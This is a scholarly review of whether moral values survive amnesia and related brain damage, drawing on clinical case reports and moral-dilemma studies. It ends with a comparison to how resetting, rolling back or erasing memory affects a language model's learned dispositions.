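# Moral Character After Memory Loss: Amnesia, Dementia and Resettable Artificial Learners

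## The question and the kinds of memory it involves

Moral character means a person's lasting moral dispositions, such as kindness, selfishness or a habit of keeping promises. People have long asked how much of it depends on memory. Someone with profound amnesia from brain damage may recall nothing of their own life, neither their wedding nor this morning's breakfast, and still thank the nurse and hold the door for a stranger. Brain damage can also make someone callous without impairing their memory.

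The best-known modern example of callousness with memory intact is EVR, a comptroller in a home-building firm who had a tumour removed from his frontal lobes. His intelligence and memory remained good after the surgery. But *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* (de Oliveira-Souza, Paranhos and colleagues, 2019) recounts that he lost his social tact and went bankrupt, and that his wife and friends abandoned him. He had learned ordinary social rules and followed them for most of his life, but he stopped acting on them after the operation.

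Whether a person's values survive memory loss is easily confused with whether observers judge that the person survives. A daughter may say that her father "is gone" even though he is as gentle as ever, or insist that he is still himself after he has begun to steal. Her judgment is poor evidence of what he values, though it is good evidence of how people think about identity.

### The episodic necessity hypothesis

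The strongest claim for the importance of memory is that a human being needs episodic memory to be, or to remain, a self, a person or an agent. Episodic memory is the ability to recall particular events as things one lived through. Carl Craver, a philosopher at Washington University in St. Louis who disputes the claim, calls it the episodic necessity hypothesis. The hypothesis descends from John Locke's theory that a person's identity reaches back as far as their memory does. It also draws on the cases of K.C. and similar patients. According to WashU's *Those with episodic amnesia are not ‘stuck in time’* (2014), many scientists thought K.C. lived in a permanent present because he could neither recall his past nor say what he might do tomorrow.

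One clear case of a moral agent without episodic memory would refute the hypothesis that such memory is necessary, and its defenders would have to fall back on a weaker claim, perhaps that episodic memory helps. However, "be or remain" combines the claim that people need episodic memory to become moral agents with the claim that they need it to remain so. An adult who loses episodic memory and stays honest counts against the second claim. The case leaves the first open, because that adult had decades of episodic memory in which to become honest.

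Moral character is a good test case for the hypothesis, because someone who holds lasting values and acts on them is one of the clearest examples of an agent.

### Remembering, knowing and habit

The psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic from semantic memory. According to *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, he originally described episodic memory as the recall of specific events and semantic memory as a mental thesaurus of language and facts. Both can be about oneself. *Autobiographical memory impairment in genetic generalized epilepsies* gives an example of each. Recalling one's first day in Rome, when a late flight meant missing the owner of the house and ringing her from the metro, is episodic. Knowing that one spent Fridays practising the trumpet at fifteen is semantic, because it doesn't require recalling any particular Friday. Similarly, a woman could know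 that she is honest without being able to recall anything honest she did.

The boundary between episodic and semantic memory is less clear than the definitions suggest. *Beyond the episodic–semantic continuum* points out that Tulving offered the distinction as a "pretheoretical" first step and that later researchers came to treat the two as cleanly separate systems. A patient who tells a story about their youth may be reliving the event or repeating a family anecdote, and the examiner has to work out which.

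Implicit memory is the lasting effect of experience on behaviour, and it doesn't require conscious recall. *Conscious and Unconscious Memory Systems* (2015) lists its main forms as habits, skills, simple conditioning and priming, which makes something recently encountered easier to recognise. The usual example is riding a bicycle. Squire (2009), in *Memory and Brain Systems*, gives an example closer to character. A child knocked down by a large dog may keep both a memory of the event and a lasting fear of dogs, and as an adult experiences that fear as a personality trait rather than as a memory.

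Squire adds that people learn whether things are good or bad for them largely in this implicit way. If moral feeling grows out of such learning, it could outlast the memory of whatever taught it. That link is very uncertain, because the experiments Squire goes on to describe concern rats that learn to fear a tone or a light, which is quite different from a person's disgust at cruelty. Habits can also fail when circumstances change. Squire reports that severely amnesic patients slowly learned a task by trial and error, although they could not say what the task was at the start of each session. When the experimenters changed its format, the patients' performance collapsed. Courtesy based on habit alone might likewise hold up in routine greetings but fail in a less familiar situation, such as a quarrel over a will.

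### Amnesia and the brain

Allen (2018), in *Classic and recent advances in understanding amnesia*, defines amnesia broadly as a profound loss of memory. Retrograde amnesia is the loss of memories from before the injury. A man with it might wake in hospital unable to recall his daughter's wedding the previous spring. Anterograde amnesia prevents new memories from forming, so a patient might meet his doctor on Monday and introduce himself again on Tuesday. Most patients have some of each.

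Amnesia consistently impairs episodic memory. Patients keep their skills and often the facts they learned before the injury, but researchers still disagree about how well they can learn new facts. According to Allen, retrograde amnesia affects recent memories most. However, *Human retrograde amnesia and memory consolidation* reports pooled results from trauma patients whose recall of events in their own lives did not follow this pattern. Few real patients lose all their memories, as people do in philosophers' thought experiments. Even H.M., the most famous amnesic patient, kept memories of his childhood.

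Two brain areas matter most in this report. The hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe, is the area most often damaged in amnesia. People need it to form and recall episodic memories, such as where they parked the car that morning. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a lower, central part of the frontal lobes, was among the areas that EVR's tumour and surgery damaged. In everyday life, it contributes something like the twinge that stops a person from teasing a colleague who has just had bad news. Damage there can alter moral feeling and conduct while leaving memory largely intact.

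Brain injury can cause lasting antisocial change, but it does not always do so. De Oliveira-Souza and colleagues gathered 85 published cases of such change, which they consider surprisingly few given the length of the historical record. They also cite patients who showed no antisocial change despite extensive damage to both frontal lobes.

### Four ways to measure moral character

Asking whether someone's character has changed is too coarse a question for a test. Researchers can measure at least four things separately:

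- **Stated values:** what a person says matters to them, in an interview or on a questionnaire.
- **Judgments about cases:** the person's verdict on a described act, such as a customer's keeping the extra change a cashier hands over by mistake.
- **Feelings towards others:** concern, guilt or indifference, which researchers gauge from self-report or from bodily signs such as sweating.
- **Conduct:** what the person does, in the laboratory or in the ordinary life that relatives and employers see.

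These can conflict within one patient. EVR, for example, knew the rules but broke them. A more recent example comes from *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* (Scheffer, Reber and colleagues, 2026), a study of 13 people with damage to that area. On each of 40 trials, participants chose between two decks of cards, one for feeling what a child refugee in a photograph was feeling and the other for only describing the child's appearance. The researchers expected the patients to avoid the empathy deck, but the patients chose it 47 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 37 per cent for healthy volunteers. These differences were too small to mean much.

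Earlier studies of people with this kind of damage had found weaker bodily arousal at the sight of others in pain, and less generosity in games with money. A psychologist who used only the money games would therefore report a deficit in concern for others that the card task did not show. Scheffer and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory study of 13 patients cannot settle how willing such people are to empathise at home.

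### Acquiring, keeping and applying a value

A person acquires a value, keeps it and applies it, and memory could matter at one of these stages and not at others. A boy may acquire the value of honesty when he sees his friend cry over a lie. He keeps it if he still cares about honesty twenty years later, whether or not he can recall the friend. He applies it when he notices that the sales pitch he is about to give would mislead someone, and changes the pitch.

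Age at injury affects acquisition. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* describes two people who injured the ventromedial prefrontal cortex in early childhood and who, as young adults, lacked empathy and behaved amorally. Unlike EVR, they had lost that tissue before they had much chance to learn what it helps people learn. Early damage to the hippocampus seems to have a different effect. *Slowly learned but not forgotten* summarises a well-known group of cases in which children grew up with normal intelligence, literacy and general knowledge although they could barely remember events. A child can evidently learn a great deal without episodic memory, but these findings concern facts and schooling, not whether the children acquired values.

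Amnesia seems most likely to do harm when people apply their moral standards. A man cannot keep a promise he has forgotten making, however much he cares about promises. *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior* (Rubin, Watson and colleagues, 2014) reviews an experiment that found subtler effects. Participants rated the character of strangers, saw scenarios in which the strangers behaved well, badly or neutrally, and then rated them again. People with ventromedial prefrontal damage changed their ratings least. People with hippocampal amnesia changed theirs most, and ended up rating the strangers as either very good or very bad. They could evidently tell a good act from a bad one. Rubin and colleagues think they gave too much weight to the event in front of them because they had no memories of other occasions to weigh against it. If so, the patients had kept their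 moral standards but applied them crudely.

The same review reports that people with hippocampal amnesia score low on empathy questionnaires. This finding is harder to interpret because the questionnaires ask people how they usually behave, for example whether they try to see things from the point of view of someone who has upset them. A person who cannot recall any quarrels has little to base an answer on.

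### What an artificial learner can lose

The same distinctions apply, with some strain, to artificial learners. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce language, can hold what it knows in three places, which *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) arranges as layers. The innermost layer is the weights, the numbers inside the neural network. Training adjusts them gradually, and they store general knowledge, skills and whatever settled tendencies the model has. The outermost layer is the context, the text the model currently has in view, including its instructions and the conversation so far. The middle layer is external memory, usually files. *When Memories Get Good* describes an arrangement in which a model finishes a task and then writes short notes that stay permanently in its context, such as a company's preference for messages in German. The model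 also saves longer documentation to a disk and opens it only when a later task calls for it.

A context of 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can hold as much text as a 300-page book, according to *are we in a continual learning overhang*. But nothing in the context passes into the weights by itself, and the context is gone when the conversation ends. Carrying summaries over to the next session helps only in part. In the experiments of *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026), three rounds of summarising kept 36.8 per cent of the knowledge, while further training that wrote it into the weights kept 80.4 per cent. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) likens this training to sleep, when the hippocampus replays recent events so that the cortex gradually learns them.

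An operator can make such a system "forget" in four ways. In the table, a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved earlier in training.

| Operation | What the operator does | What remains | Nearest human loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context reset | Clears the text or working state in view | All the weights, and any memory files | Anterograde amnesia, if resets recur |
| Rollback | Restores the weights to a checkpoint | Only what the weights held at the checkpoint, plus any files | None |
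| Erasure from records | Deletes a chosen experience from files or logs | All the weights, and the other records | Losing a page from a diary one relies on |
| Erasure from weights | Alters the weights to remove a chosen experience's influence | Ideally, everything else the system learned | None |

Both *Nested Learning* (2025) and *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) compare language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old knowledge but cannot add to it. The comparison is fair, but it understates the loss, because Squire's amnesic patients still picked up habits from sessions they could not recall, while a model with fixed weights does not. If the model grows more patient over a long conversation, a context reset removes the patience along with the conversation, unless something saved in a file restores it.

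Memory files let the effects of experience build up from one session to the next. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* argues that models with lasting memory will accumulate new beliefs and behaviours, and that their effective alignment, roughly how well their conduct matches what people intend, may shift as a result. A model that reads its own notes after a reset is somewhat like an amnesic person with a diary, because it has facts about its past but no recollection of it. Deleting an entry may therefore remove the lesson as well as the record if the lesson was stored only in the file, but not if training had already worked the lesson into the weights.

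Rollback has no human counterpart because it undoes the learning as well as the recollection. A woman who loses ten years to retrograde amnesia may still flinch at dogs because one bit her during those years. But if engineers save a checkpoint on Monday, spend the week training the model to refuse requests to falsify accounts, and restore Monday's copy on Friday, the model loses both the facts it learned that week and whatever change made it refuse. Erasure from the weights is meant to remove both for one chosen experience. It matters most when that experience is a formative episode, one that helped to shape the system's values. The equivalent for Squire's frightened child would be to remove the fear along with the memory of the dog.

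A rollback is a limited test of the episodic necessity hypothesis because it removes both the record of the training and the training's effect on the weights. If the model falsifies accounts after a rollback, nobody can conclude that its honesty depended on remembering how it became honest. A fairer test would remove the record but keep the effect on the weights.

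## Case reports of people with profound amnesia

Profound amnesia is the closest human equivalent of that fairer test, but researchers studied most of the famous patients to learn about memory rather than morals. Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom (1996) wrote in *Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient* that neuropsychologists had rarely studied how their patients lived or got on with other people. Most of the evidence about character therefore comes from descriptions by relatives and researchers, and from a few formal tests of what patients know about themselves.

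### H.M.

In 1953 a surgeon tried to cure Henry Molaison's epilepsy by removing the inner part of both his temporal lobes, including much of each hippocampus. Afterwards Molaison, known as H.M., could not recognise staff who looked after him several times a day, or learn the way to the bathroom (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*). He left hospital two weeks after the operation, unable to form lasting memories of his own life.

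Much of what is known about H.M. as a person comes from Suzanne Corkin, a neuroscientist who studied him for decades and wrote a book about him. Davidson, Drouin and colleagues cite her work in *Memory as Social Glue* (2012) when they observe that many amnesic patients keep excellent manners. Courtesy is only a small part of moral character, though.

H.M. lost his friends after the operation. He lived with relatives until they could no longer care for him, and then in a nursing home. Corkin told Davidson and colleagues that even in his later years, he and certain other residents preferred one another's company. Davidson's group calls these bonds "quasi-friendships".

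H.M. also kept a sense of being the same person, although he remembered almost nothing of the decades after his surgery. This does not show that he kept his values, because a man could feel that he had stayed the same while growing more selfish. Klein (2014), in *Sameness and the self*, separates the feeling of having stayed the same from the evidence for it.

### K.C.

Kent Cochrane, known as K.C., was 30 when he rode his motorcycle off the road in October 1981. *Neuropathology of a remarkable case of memory impairment informs human memory* (Gao, Keith and colleagues, 2020) describes him as a boisterous young man who spent late nights in bars, travelled to Mardi Gras with fraternity brothers and took risks that probably contributed to several earlier mishaps. He was unconscious for three days after the accident.

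He never again recalled any event from his life. Researchers took him to houses he had lived in and schools he had attended, and showed him family photographs. He often recognised the people in the pictures but remembered no events involving them. He still knew many facts about himself and the world. He could play chess and the piano and explain how to change a tyre, but had no memory of learning these things.

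Davidson and colleagues describe K.C. in later years as very polite, cooperative and friendly, but also tranquil and reserved. He rarely started a conversation. He and others said he had been an extroverted thrill-seeker before the accident. Doctors who examined him in 1986 noted marked apathy and flattened emotion.

So K.C.'s personality changed considerably, but it is less clear whether his moral character did. Becoming quieter doesn't make a person less honest, and giving up risky adventures is not a loss of values. His apathy is more worrying, because someone who cares less about everything presumably cares less about other people too. But K.C. wasn't indifferent to his own future, since he could still weigh a small sum of money now against a larger one later.

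It is also unclear whether memory loss caused the change. K.C. died in 2014, and his family donated his brain to science. Gao and colleagues found that the right hippocampus was 91 per cent smaller than in healthy people of his age and the left 83 per cent smaller. They also found a lesion about five centimetres long in the left frontal lobe, and small areas of bruising on the underside of both frontal lobes, in or near the ventromedial area. Frontal damage of this kind could make someone withdrawn even without memory loss.

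Because K.C.'s brain damage was so widespread, the traits he kept are easier to interpret than the ones that changed. If he remained polite with almost no hippocampus, then politeness doesn't need an intact one. But any of half a dozen injuries could be responsible if he became reserved.

The case of another patient, D.A., makes it less likely that memory loss is the whole explanation. In 1993 he contracted encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain, which damaged his hippocampus and some of the same frontal region. His memory problems ended his professional career. Yet Davidson and colleagues describe him as still warm-hearted and gregarious, with a keen sense of humour that he uses to compensate for his memory loss. Severe amnesia evidently does not always make a sociable man withdrawn.

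### Tests of self-knowledge

Endel Tulving twice gave K.C. a list of adjectives and asked which ones described him. He also asked K.C.'s mother to rate her son. Stanley Klein and his colleagues later ran similar tests on two other patients, W.J. and D.B. In the table, K.C.'s figures are percentages of matching answers. The figures for W.J. and D.B. are correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, with the figure for healthy volunteers in brackets.

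| Patient | Agreement between the patient's two self-ratings | Agreement with someone close |
|---|---|---|
| K.C. | 78% | 73% (mother) |
| W.J. | 0.74 (0.78) | 0.65 (0.65), boyfriend |
| D.B. | 0.69 (0.74) | 0.64 (0.62), daughter |

W.J. was an 18-year-old student who hit her head in a fall and temporarily lost her memory of the previous six or seven months, roughly her first term at college. Klein and colleagues read her 24 words, such as "car" and "lonely", and asked her to recall an event from the past six months related to each. She recalled none, while healthy students recalled one for 96 per cent of the words. She did know which classes she had taken and her teachers' names. Five days after the fall, she rated how well 80 traits described her at college, and she rated them again four weeks later, when her memory had returned. Her two sets of ratings agreed about as well as those of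 students without memory loss.

To check whether she was simply describing the girl she remembered from high school, Klein and colleagues also had her rate her high-school self while she was amnesic. Those ratings matched her later account of her college self less closely, with a correlation of 0.53. She therefore seems to have known something about how she had changed at college, although she could not remember being there. Klein and colleagues concede that her amnesia was incomplete. She may have drawn on older memories, and the trait words may have prompted her to recall some events that the cue words had not.

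D.B.'s loss was much greater. He was a 78-year-old man who had a heart attack while playing basketball, and lack of oxygen damaged his brain. *A Social–Cognitive Neuroscience Analysis of the Self* (Klein, Rozendal and Cosmides, 2002) reports that he could not recall a single event from his life. He had also forgotten many facts. He answered 42 per cent of questions about his own biography, compared with 92 per cent for two healthy people of similar age, and he thought British explorers had discovered America in the 1800s. Yet his view of his own personality matched his daughter's view of him about as well as the healthy parents' views of themselves matched their children's views of them.

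Flattery doesn't explain this result. If D.B. had just picked traits that sound good in an elderly father, his answers should have matched the other participants' children's ratings of their own parents equally well, but that correlation averaged only 0.30. He also rated 14 traits from an unflattering group, which included "prejudiced" and "ungrateful", as at least somewhat true of himself. He knew his daughter's traits much less well. His ratings of her correlated with her own at only 0.23, compared with 0.61 for the healthy parents. Klein and colleagues concluded that whatever supports knowledge of one's own traits can survive the loss of much other knowledge.

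Knowledge of one's own traits does not always survive amnesia intact. Stendardi, De Luca and colleagues (2023), in *Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory*, tested S.G., who had lost memories of his past after his brain was deprived of oxygen. He was less certain than other people about his own traits. People also usually remember words better after judging whether the words describe them, but S.G. did not.

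### Knowing a trait and having it

These patients' scores are not direct evidence that they were still kind or honest. A man whose family has told him for forty years that he is generous may go on believing it long after he has stopped giving anything away, and someone else may be generous without knowing it.

K.R., a woman with Alzheimer's disease, is an example of the first kind. Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues (2016) review her case in *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation*. Her behaviour had changed since her diagnosis, but she was unaware of it. Her description of herself matched the woman her daughter and son-in-law remembered, but not the woman her daughter and a paid caregiver now saw every day.

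K.C.'s ratings of his own personality matched his mother's view of what he was like after the accident, not her view of what he had been like before. He had somehow learned that he was now quieter, although he could not remember any particular occasion when he had been quiet.

There are two main explanations for the difference. *Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge* attributes it to semantic memory. K.C.'s was largely intact, so he could slowly learn new facts about himself, while K.R.'s disease had damaged hers and left her with an old description of herself. Juskenaite and colleagues propose instead that patients can answer questions about their traits without consulting stored facts. A man asked whether he is independent imagines facing a problem he can't solve, notices whether he feels inclined to tackle it alone, and answers accordingly. On this account, K.R. could still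 sense her inclinations but no longer grasped how other people would judge the resulting behaviour.

Which explanation is right matters for moral character, because an accurate self-rating is evidence that patients still have their inclinations only if they consult those inclinations to answer. If they rely on stored facts about themselves, the rating shows only that the facts are current. Testing people soon after their personality has changed, before they have had time to learn about the change, could show which they use. Juskenaite and colleagues knew of no such study.

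Even the second explanation would give only limited support, because the questionnaires cover personality in general, not just moral character. The list includes "sociable" and "boring" as well as "undependable". A patient could agree with his daughter about most of 60 adjectives and still be badly wrong about the few that concern how he treats people.

### Korsakoff's syndrome and dissociative amnesia

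The neurologist Oliver Sacks wrote about a patient whose character was harder to judge. Jimmie G., the subject of "The Lost Mariner" in *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985), had Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder caused by a lack of vitamin B1, usually after years of heavy drinking. He was a former sailor in his late forties who believed he was nineteen and it was still 1945. He forgot new acquaintances within minutes. Jimmie seemed so adrift to Sacks that Sacks asked the nuns at the home where Jimmie lived whether they thought Jimmie had a soul. They told Sacks to watch him in chapel, where Sacks saw that Jimmie was completely absorbed in the Mass.

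The scene is moving, but it is weak evidence about moral character. It shows that Jimmie could still be attentive and reverent, but not how he would treat someone who got in his way. He also remembered his childhood and youth vividly, so if his faith began then, he had not lost the experiences that formed it.

Dissociative amnesia has psychological causes, often severe stress, and patients can lose memories of facts as well as events. Some don't know their own name. Researchers have also documented changes in how such patients relate to other people. In *Social cognition in a case of amnesia with neurodevelopmental mechanisms*, Staniloiu, Borsutzky and colleagues (2013) cite a patient who became "less aware of the feelings of other individuals" and began to take jokes literally. They also mention two teenagers with the condition who did poorly at judging people's feelings from photographs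 of their eyes. In another series, three of the four patients who took the same test had difficulty with it.

These are mostly failures to read feelings, and someone who reads feelings poorly may still care about them. For example, a woman who misses the signs that her brother is upset may comfort him as soon as he tells her. None of these reports describes an honest person who became dishonest, or a generous one who became mean. Dissociative amnesia also often occurs with depression, which can itself make people worse at reading others, so it's hard to say how much the memory loss contributed.

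### Friends and family

Friendship depends on how someone behaves over months and years, so it might seem a better guide to character than a questionnaire. Davidson and colleagues used a standard survey to record the close relationships of K.C., D.A. and a younger woman, H.C. K.C. had five and D.A. had six. Twenty healthy older men averaged nearly ten, but their totals ranged from 2 to 22, so both K.C. and D.A. were within the normal range.

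About four-fifths of K.C. and D.A.'s close relationships were with immediate family, compared with about half for the healthy men. K.C. had made no new close friend in the three decades since his accident, and D.A. had made one in two decades. With so few patients, neither difference was statistically reliable, but the two men took part in clearly fewer social activities than the comparison group. When a researcher asked K.C. whether he was lonely, he said no.

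A shrinking circle of friends is weak evidence that a patient's character has worsened, because amnesia itself makes friendships harder to keep. A patient may forget that a friend's father died last year and ask how he is. The friend may well feel hurt, even though the patient meant the question kindly. Clive Wearing, a British patient with very severe amnesia, has asked strangers in cafés whether they were the Prime Minister. His wife Deborah explained that each stranger seemed to him the first person he had seen since waking, so he thought they must be important.

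Surviving relationships do not necessarily show that a patient's character is intact, since many are with parents, spouses and siblings, who might stay out of duty however the patient behaved. New relationships are more informative. A woman known as Angie formed several close relationships and remarried after her injury, although she was profoundly amnesic. She worked hard to hide her memory problem. Another patient, N.A., lost his old friends but became popular at his day centre.

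H.C. never developed normal episodic memory after a probable lack of oxygen at about a week old, so her case is relevant to how people acquire a character as well as how they keep one. At 23 she had seven close relationships, about average for young women, and was engaged to be married. Davidson and colleagues describe her as bubbly and agreeable. She evidently learned to form a lasting attachment without normal memory for events, which is some evidence against the claim that people need episodic memory to become moral agents. The evidence is limited because Davidson and colleagues did not test her honesty or fairness, and because her hippocampus was shrunken, not absent.

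### How far to trust the case reports

Descriptions of these patients often come from the people who look after them. K.C. lived with his parents, and his mother's ratings served as the standard of accuracy. D.B.'s daughter, who rated him, cared for him after he left hospital. Such informants see more of a patient than a researcher could, but love or loyalty may soften their reports. Davidson and colleagues also acknowledge that relatives may not know everyone a patient confides in.

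Almost nobody measured these patients' characters before their amnesia began. K.C.'s mother had to describe his earlier personality from memory, more than ten years after the accident. Davidson and colleagues considered reconstructing K.C.'s and D.A.'s social lives from before their amnesia, but dropped the idea when they realised that healthy volunteers would struggle to give reliable answers about their own lives decades earlier. They suggest following new patients from the onset of amnesia instead.

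The sample is probably also skewed toward cooperative patients. K.C. took part in more than 25 published studies, which he could hardly have done if he had sworn at the examiners. An amnesic patient who became hostile or dishonest would be less likely to return for a second session, and even less likely to become a well-known case.

Perhaps the most serious difficulty is that these patients lead sheltered lives. A man in a nursing home has few chances to cheat a customer or betray a colleague, and other people keep track of his appointments and manage his money. Staniloiu and colleagues give one of the few accounts of a patient facing ordinary temptations. They studied ML, a 27-year-old with shrunken hippocampi and lifelong memory problems. ML kept lending money to people who seldom paid it back, even though he carried a note in his wallet that said not to. His guardian worried that he trusted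 people too much. ML may be unusually generous, or he may have kept lending because he didn't remember who had failed to repay him before.

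## Laboratory tests of moral judgment, empathy and choice

ML's loans are hard to interpret partly because nobody knows what another man would have done with the same borrowers. In a laboratory, researchers can give patients and healthy people the same choice and compare their answers.

### Fifty dilemmas

*Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) compared five men whose hippocampi had shrunk after an autoimmune inflammation of the brain with eleven healthy men of similar age and intelligence. The patients had fallen ill four to nine years earlier. Their language, reasoning and mood were normal, and scans showed no consistent damage outside the hippocampus. The amygdala, a neighbouring structure important for fear and other emotions, was normal in size.

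The patients in this study had poor episodic memory, but they had not lost it entirely. The damage to the hippocampus was partial. On average, their left hippocampus was 83 per cent of the healthy men's volume and the right was 88 per cent, whereas K.C. had lost more than four-fifths of each. They could still recall events from their lives, but in less detail. In a standard interview they gave an average of 33 details about the events themselves, compared with 51 for another group of healthy people.

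Each man read 50 short stories on a screen and answered yes or no to a "Would you...?" question at the end of each. The table gives the average share of yes answers, with the average number per man in brackets.

| Type of story | Example | Patients | Healthy men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-moral (18) | Steering a harvester to where it will gather more turnips | 57.8% (10.4) | 61.6% (11.1) |
| Impersonal (11) | Keeping the cash from a rich man's lost wallet | 54.5% (6.0) | 59.5% (6.5) |
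| Selfish harm (8) | Leaving an injured hiker by the road to protect the car's leather seats | 0% (0) | 2.7% (0.2) |
| Hard dilemma (13) | Shooting a dying sailor so that the rest of a submarine's crew have enough oxygen | 33.8% (4.4) | 65.0% (8.5) |

The groups differed reliably only on the hard dilemmas, most of which are about whether to kill one person to save several. The patients said yes about 22 times out of 65, compared with about 93 out of 143 for the healthy men. The patients had shifted towards deontological answers, which refuse to do harm even for a good result, whereas people with ventromedial prefrontal damage usually shift towards utilitarian ones, which save the most lives.

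McCormick and colleagues also measured how much the men's fingers sweated, a sign of emotional arousal. Both groups reacted more strongly to the hard dilemmas than to the non-moral stories, but the patients were more aroused throughout. In standardised units, the patients averaged 0.28 on the non-moral stories and 0.68 on the hard dilemmas, while the healthy men averaged −0.26 and −0.01.

Afterwards, the researchers asked the men how they had decided. The healthy men said that they had first felt how terrible it would be to kill someone and then thought about the lives they would save. Many worked out rules as they went along, for example that killing was excusable if the victim was already dying. The patients reported no such rules and judged each story separately by what felt right or wrong.

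Close relatives, who had known the patients for an average of 32 years, used seven-point scales to rate them as they were before the illness and at the time of the study. The largest increase, 2.4 points, was in being easily overwhelmed. Dependency rose by 2.0 points. Social withdrawal, lack of initiative and lack of stamina each rose by 1.8 points, while irritability hardly changed.

The ratings for insensitivity and impulsivity, two traits closer to moral character, did not differ reliably from published ratings of people with ventromedial prefrontal damage. McCormick and colleagues take this as a sign that hippocampal damage changes these traits too, but failing to find a difference between groups of five and seven patients is weak evidence for that. They also warn that the same rating can have different causes. A patient may seem to lack initiative, for example, because he has forgotten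 what he was going to do.

### A changed value or a changed way of applying it

McCormick and colleagues attribute the patients' answers to difficulty picturing scenes. People with hippocampal damage struggle to imagine events as well as to recall them. On this account, a healthy man recoils from shooting the sailor, then pictures the crew reaching the surface alive, which helps him overcome his first reaction. A patient recoils too, but can't picture this, so his answer follows his aversion. In the interviews, the healthy men said they had pictured the hard dilemmas especially vividly, while the patients mostly said they had not.

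If this is right, the patients still held their earlier values and had changed only in how they applied them to hard cases. This is consistent with their rejection of every selfish harm. The healthy men reported the same aversion to killing, so the illness had not created it. The patients also had not adopted an absolute rule against killing, because they approved of it in about a third of the hard dilemmas.

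Confusion or carelessness can't explain the answers. *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions* reports that patients with hippocampal damage make more erratic choices when they compare the value of two items. But random answering would have moved the patients' approval of the hard dilemmas from 65 per cent towards 50, not down to 34, and would have produced some yes answers about the hiker.

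There are also reasons to doubt this explanation. The patients did not need to imagine that the crew would survive, because the story stated this. People with hippocampal damage can also reason well about what might have happened instead, according to a later review by McCormick and colleagues. The explanation therefore works only if picturing a benefit moves people more than merely knowing about it. Some evidence from healthy people supports this. *A role for the medial temporal lobe subsystem in guiding prosociality* (Gaesser, Hirschfeld-Kroen and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier experiments in which imagining or remembering a scene of helping someone made people more willing to help. The study's own scans linked the strength of this effect to activity in a network that includes the hippocampus.

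Weak imagery could also have led patients to approve of more killings rather than fewer, because someone who vividly pictures the sailor's face may be less willing to shoot him. McCormick and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. The imagery explanation could have fit either result, so the observed result is weaker evidence for it.

The sweating results are also ambiguous. The patients were unusually aroused by a story about farm machinery as well as by the hard dilemmas, which aversion to killing alone can't explain. McCormick and colleagues think the arousal was a reaction to the task, because such patients normally have ordinary bodily responses. They also cite evidence that unpleasant feelings last longer in people with hippocampal damage. The different types of story were mixed together, so a patient may still have been upset by the submarine dilemma when he reached the story about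 farm machinery.

To help settle the question, McCormick and colleagues suggest showing patients each dilemma and its consequences in pictures that stay in view. *Narrative construction is intact in episodic amnesia* (2018) reports that four people with hippocampal damage told coherent stories when a picture book supplied the details, which gives some reason to think the pictures would help. If patients answered the illustrated dilemmas as healthy people do, their values would presumably be unchanged. If they still refused to shoot the sailor while looking at a picture of the rescued crew, it would seem more likely that they had come to give greater weight to not doing harm.

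On the present evidence, the more likely explanation is a change in how the patients apply their values. But the distinction becomes less clear over time. A man who follows his first feeling in every hard case for twenty years has a different disposition from the one he had before, whatever caused the change.

### Why other studies disagree

Carl Craver, the philosopher who disputes the episodic necessity hypothesis, had already given moral dilemmas to people with amnesia. *Moral judgment in episodic amnesia* (Craver, Keven and colleagues, 2016) did not find that patients were unusually reluctant to sacrifice one person for several. McCormick and colleagues offer two explanations for the conflict.

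The first is that Craver's group asked what was morally acceptable, while McCormick's asked "Would you...?" A person can calmly agree that shooting the sailor is acceptable and still feel sick at the thought of doing it. McCormick's more personal question might therefore have overwhelmed patients with emotion in a way that Craver's abstract one did not.

The second explanation is that some patients in Craver's study had damage beyond the hippocampus, possibly including the amygdala. If the refusals come from a strong emotional reaction, someone with a damaged amygdala might not have that reaction.

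In *Episodic processes in moral decisions*, Verfaellie, Hunsberger and Keane (2021) tested the effect of wording directly. They asked healthy people and patients with damage to the inner temporal lobes, which contain the hippocampus, whether harmful actions were morally acceptable, framing the question either personally or abstractly. The framing made no difference to either group. The researchers had expected the patients to differ from healthy people only when the question was personal, because only then would people imagine themselves in the situation. All but one of the patients were less willing than healthy people to accept the harmful action, and the patients rated the actions as more emotionally intense.

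Verfaellie and colleagues also asked about acceptability and still found the reluctance, so the wording is an unlikely explanation for the disagreement between the studies. Amygdala damage is a more promising one, because the one patient who did not show the reluctance had damage that extended into the amygdala on both sides of the brain. But that is only one person, and with samples this small, some of the disagreement could be due to chance.

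Verfaellie and colleagues conclude that people need the processes behind episodic memory to weigh an action's consequences in advance. Their results don't support this very directly, because the personal wording was supposed to engage those processes and it made no difference. The study does add a second group of patients who were reluctant to do harm for a greater good, which makes it less likely that the result from the five men was a fluke.

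The disagreement concerns only how patients resolve a conflict between avoiding killing and saving lives, both of which most people care about. If Craver's group is right, the patients judged much as other people do, and if McCormick's group is right, they were less willing to kill than other people. Neither result suggests that amnesia makes people indifferent to harm.

### Empathy and generosity

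The evidence on empathy is less reassuring. The low questionnaire scores that Rubin and colleagues reviewed came from *Empathy in Hippocampal Amnesia* (Beadle, Tranel and colleagues, 2013), which reports on three patients with hippocampal damage and severe memory impairment. Relatives of such patients had told the researchers that the patients had become worse at understanding other people's feelings, showing compassion and offering help.

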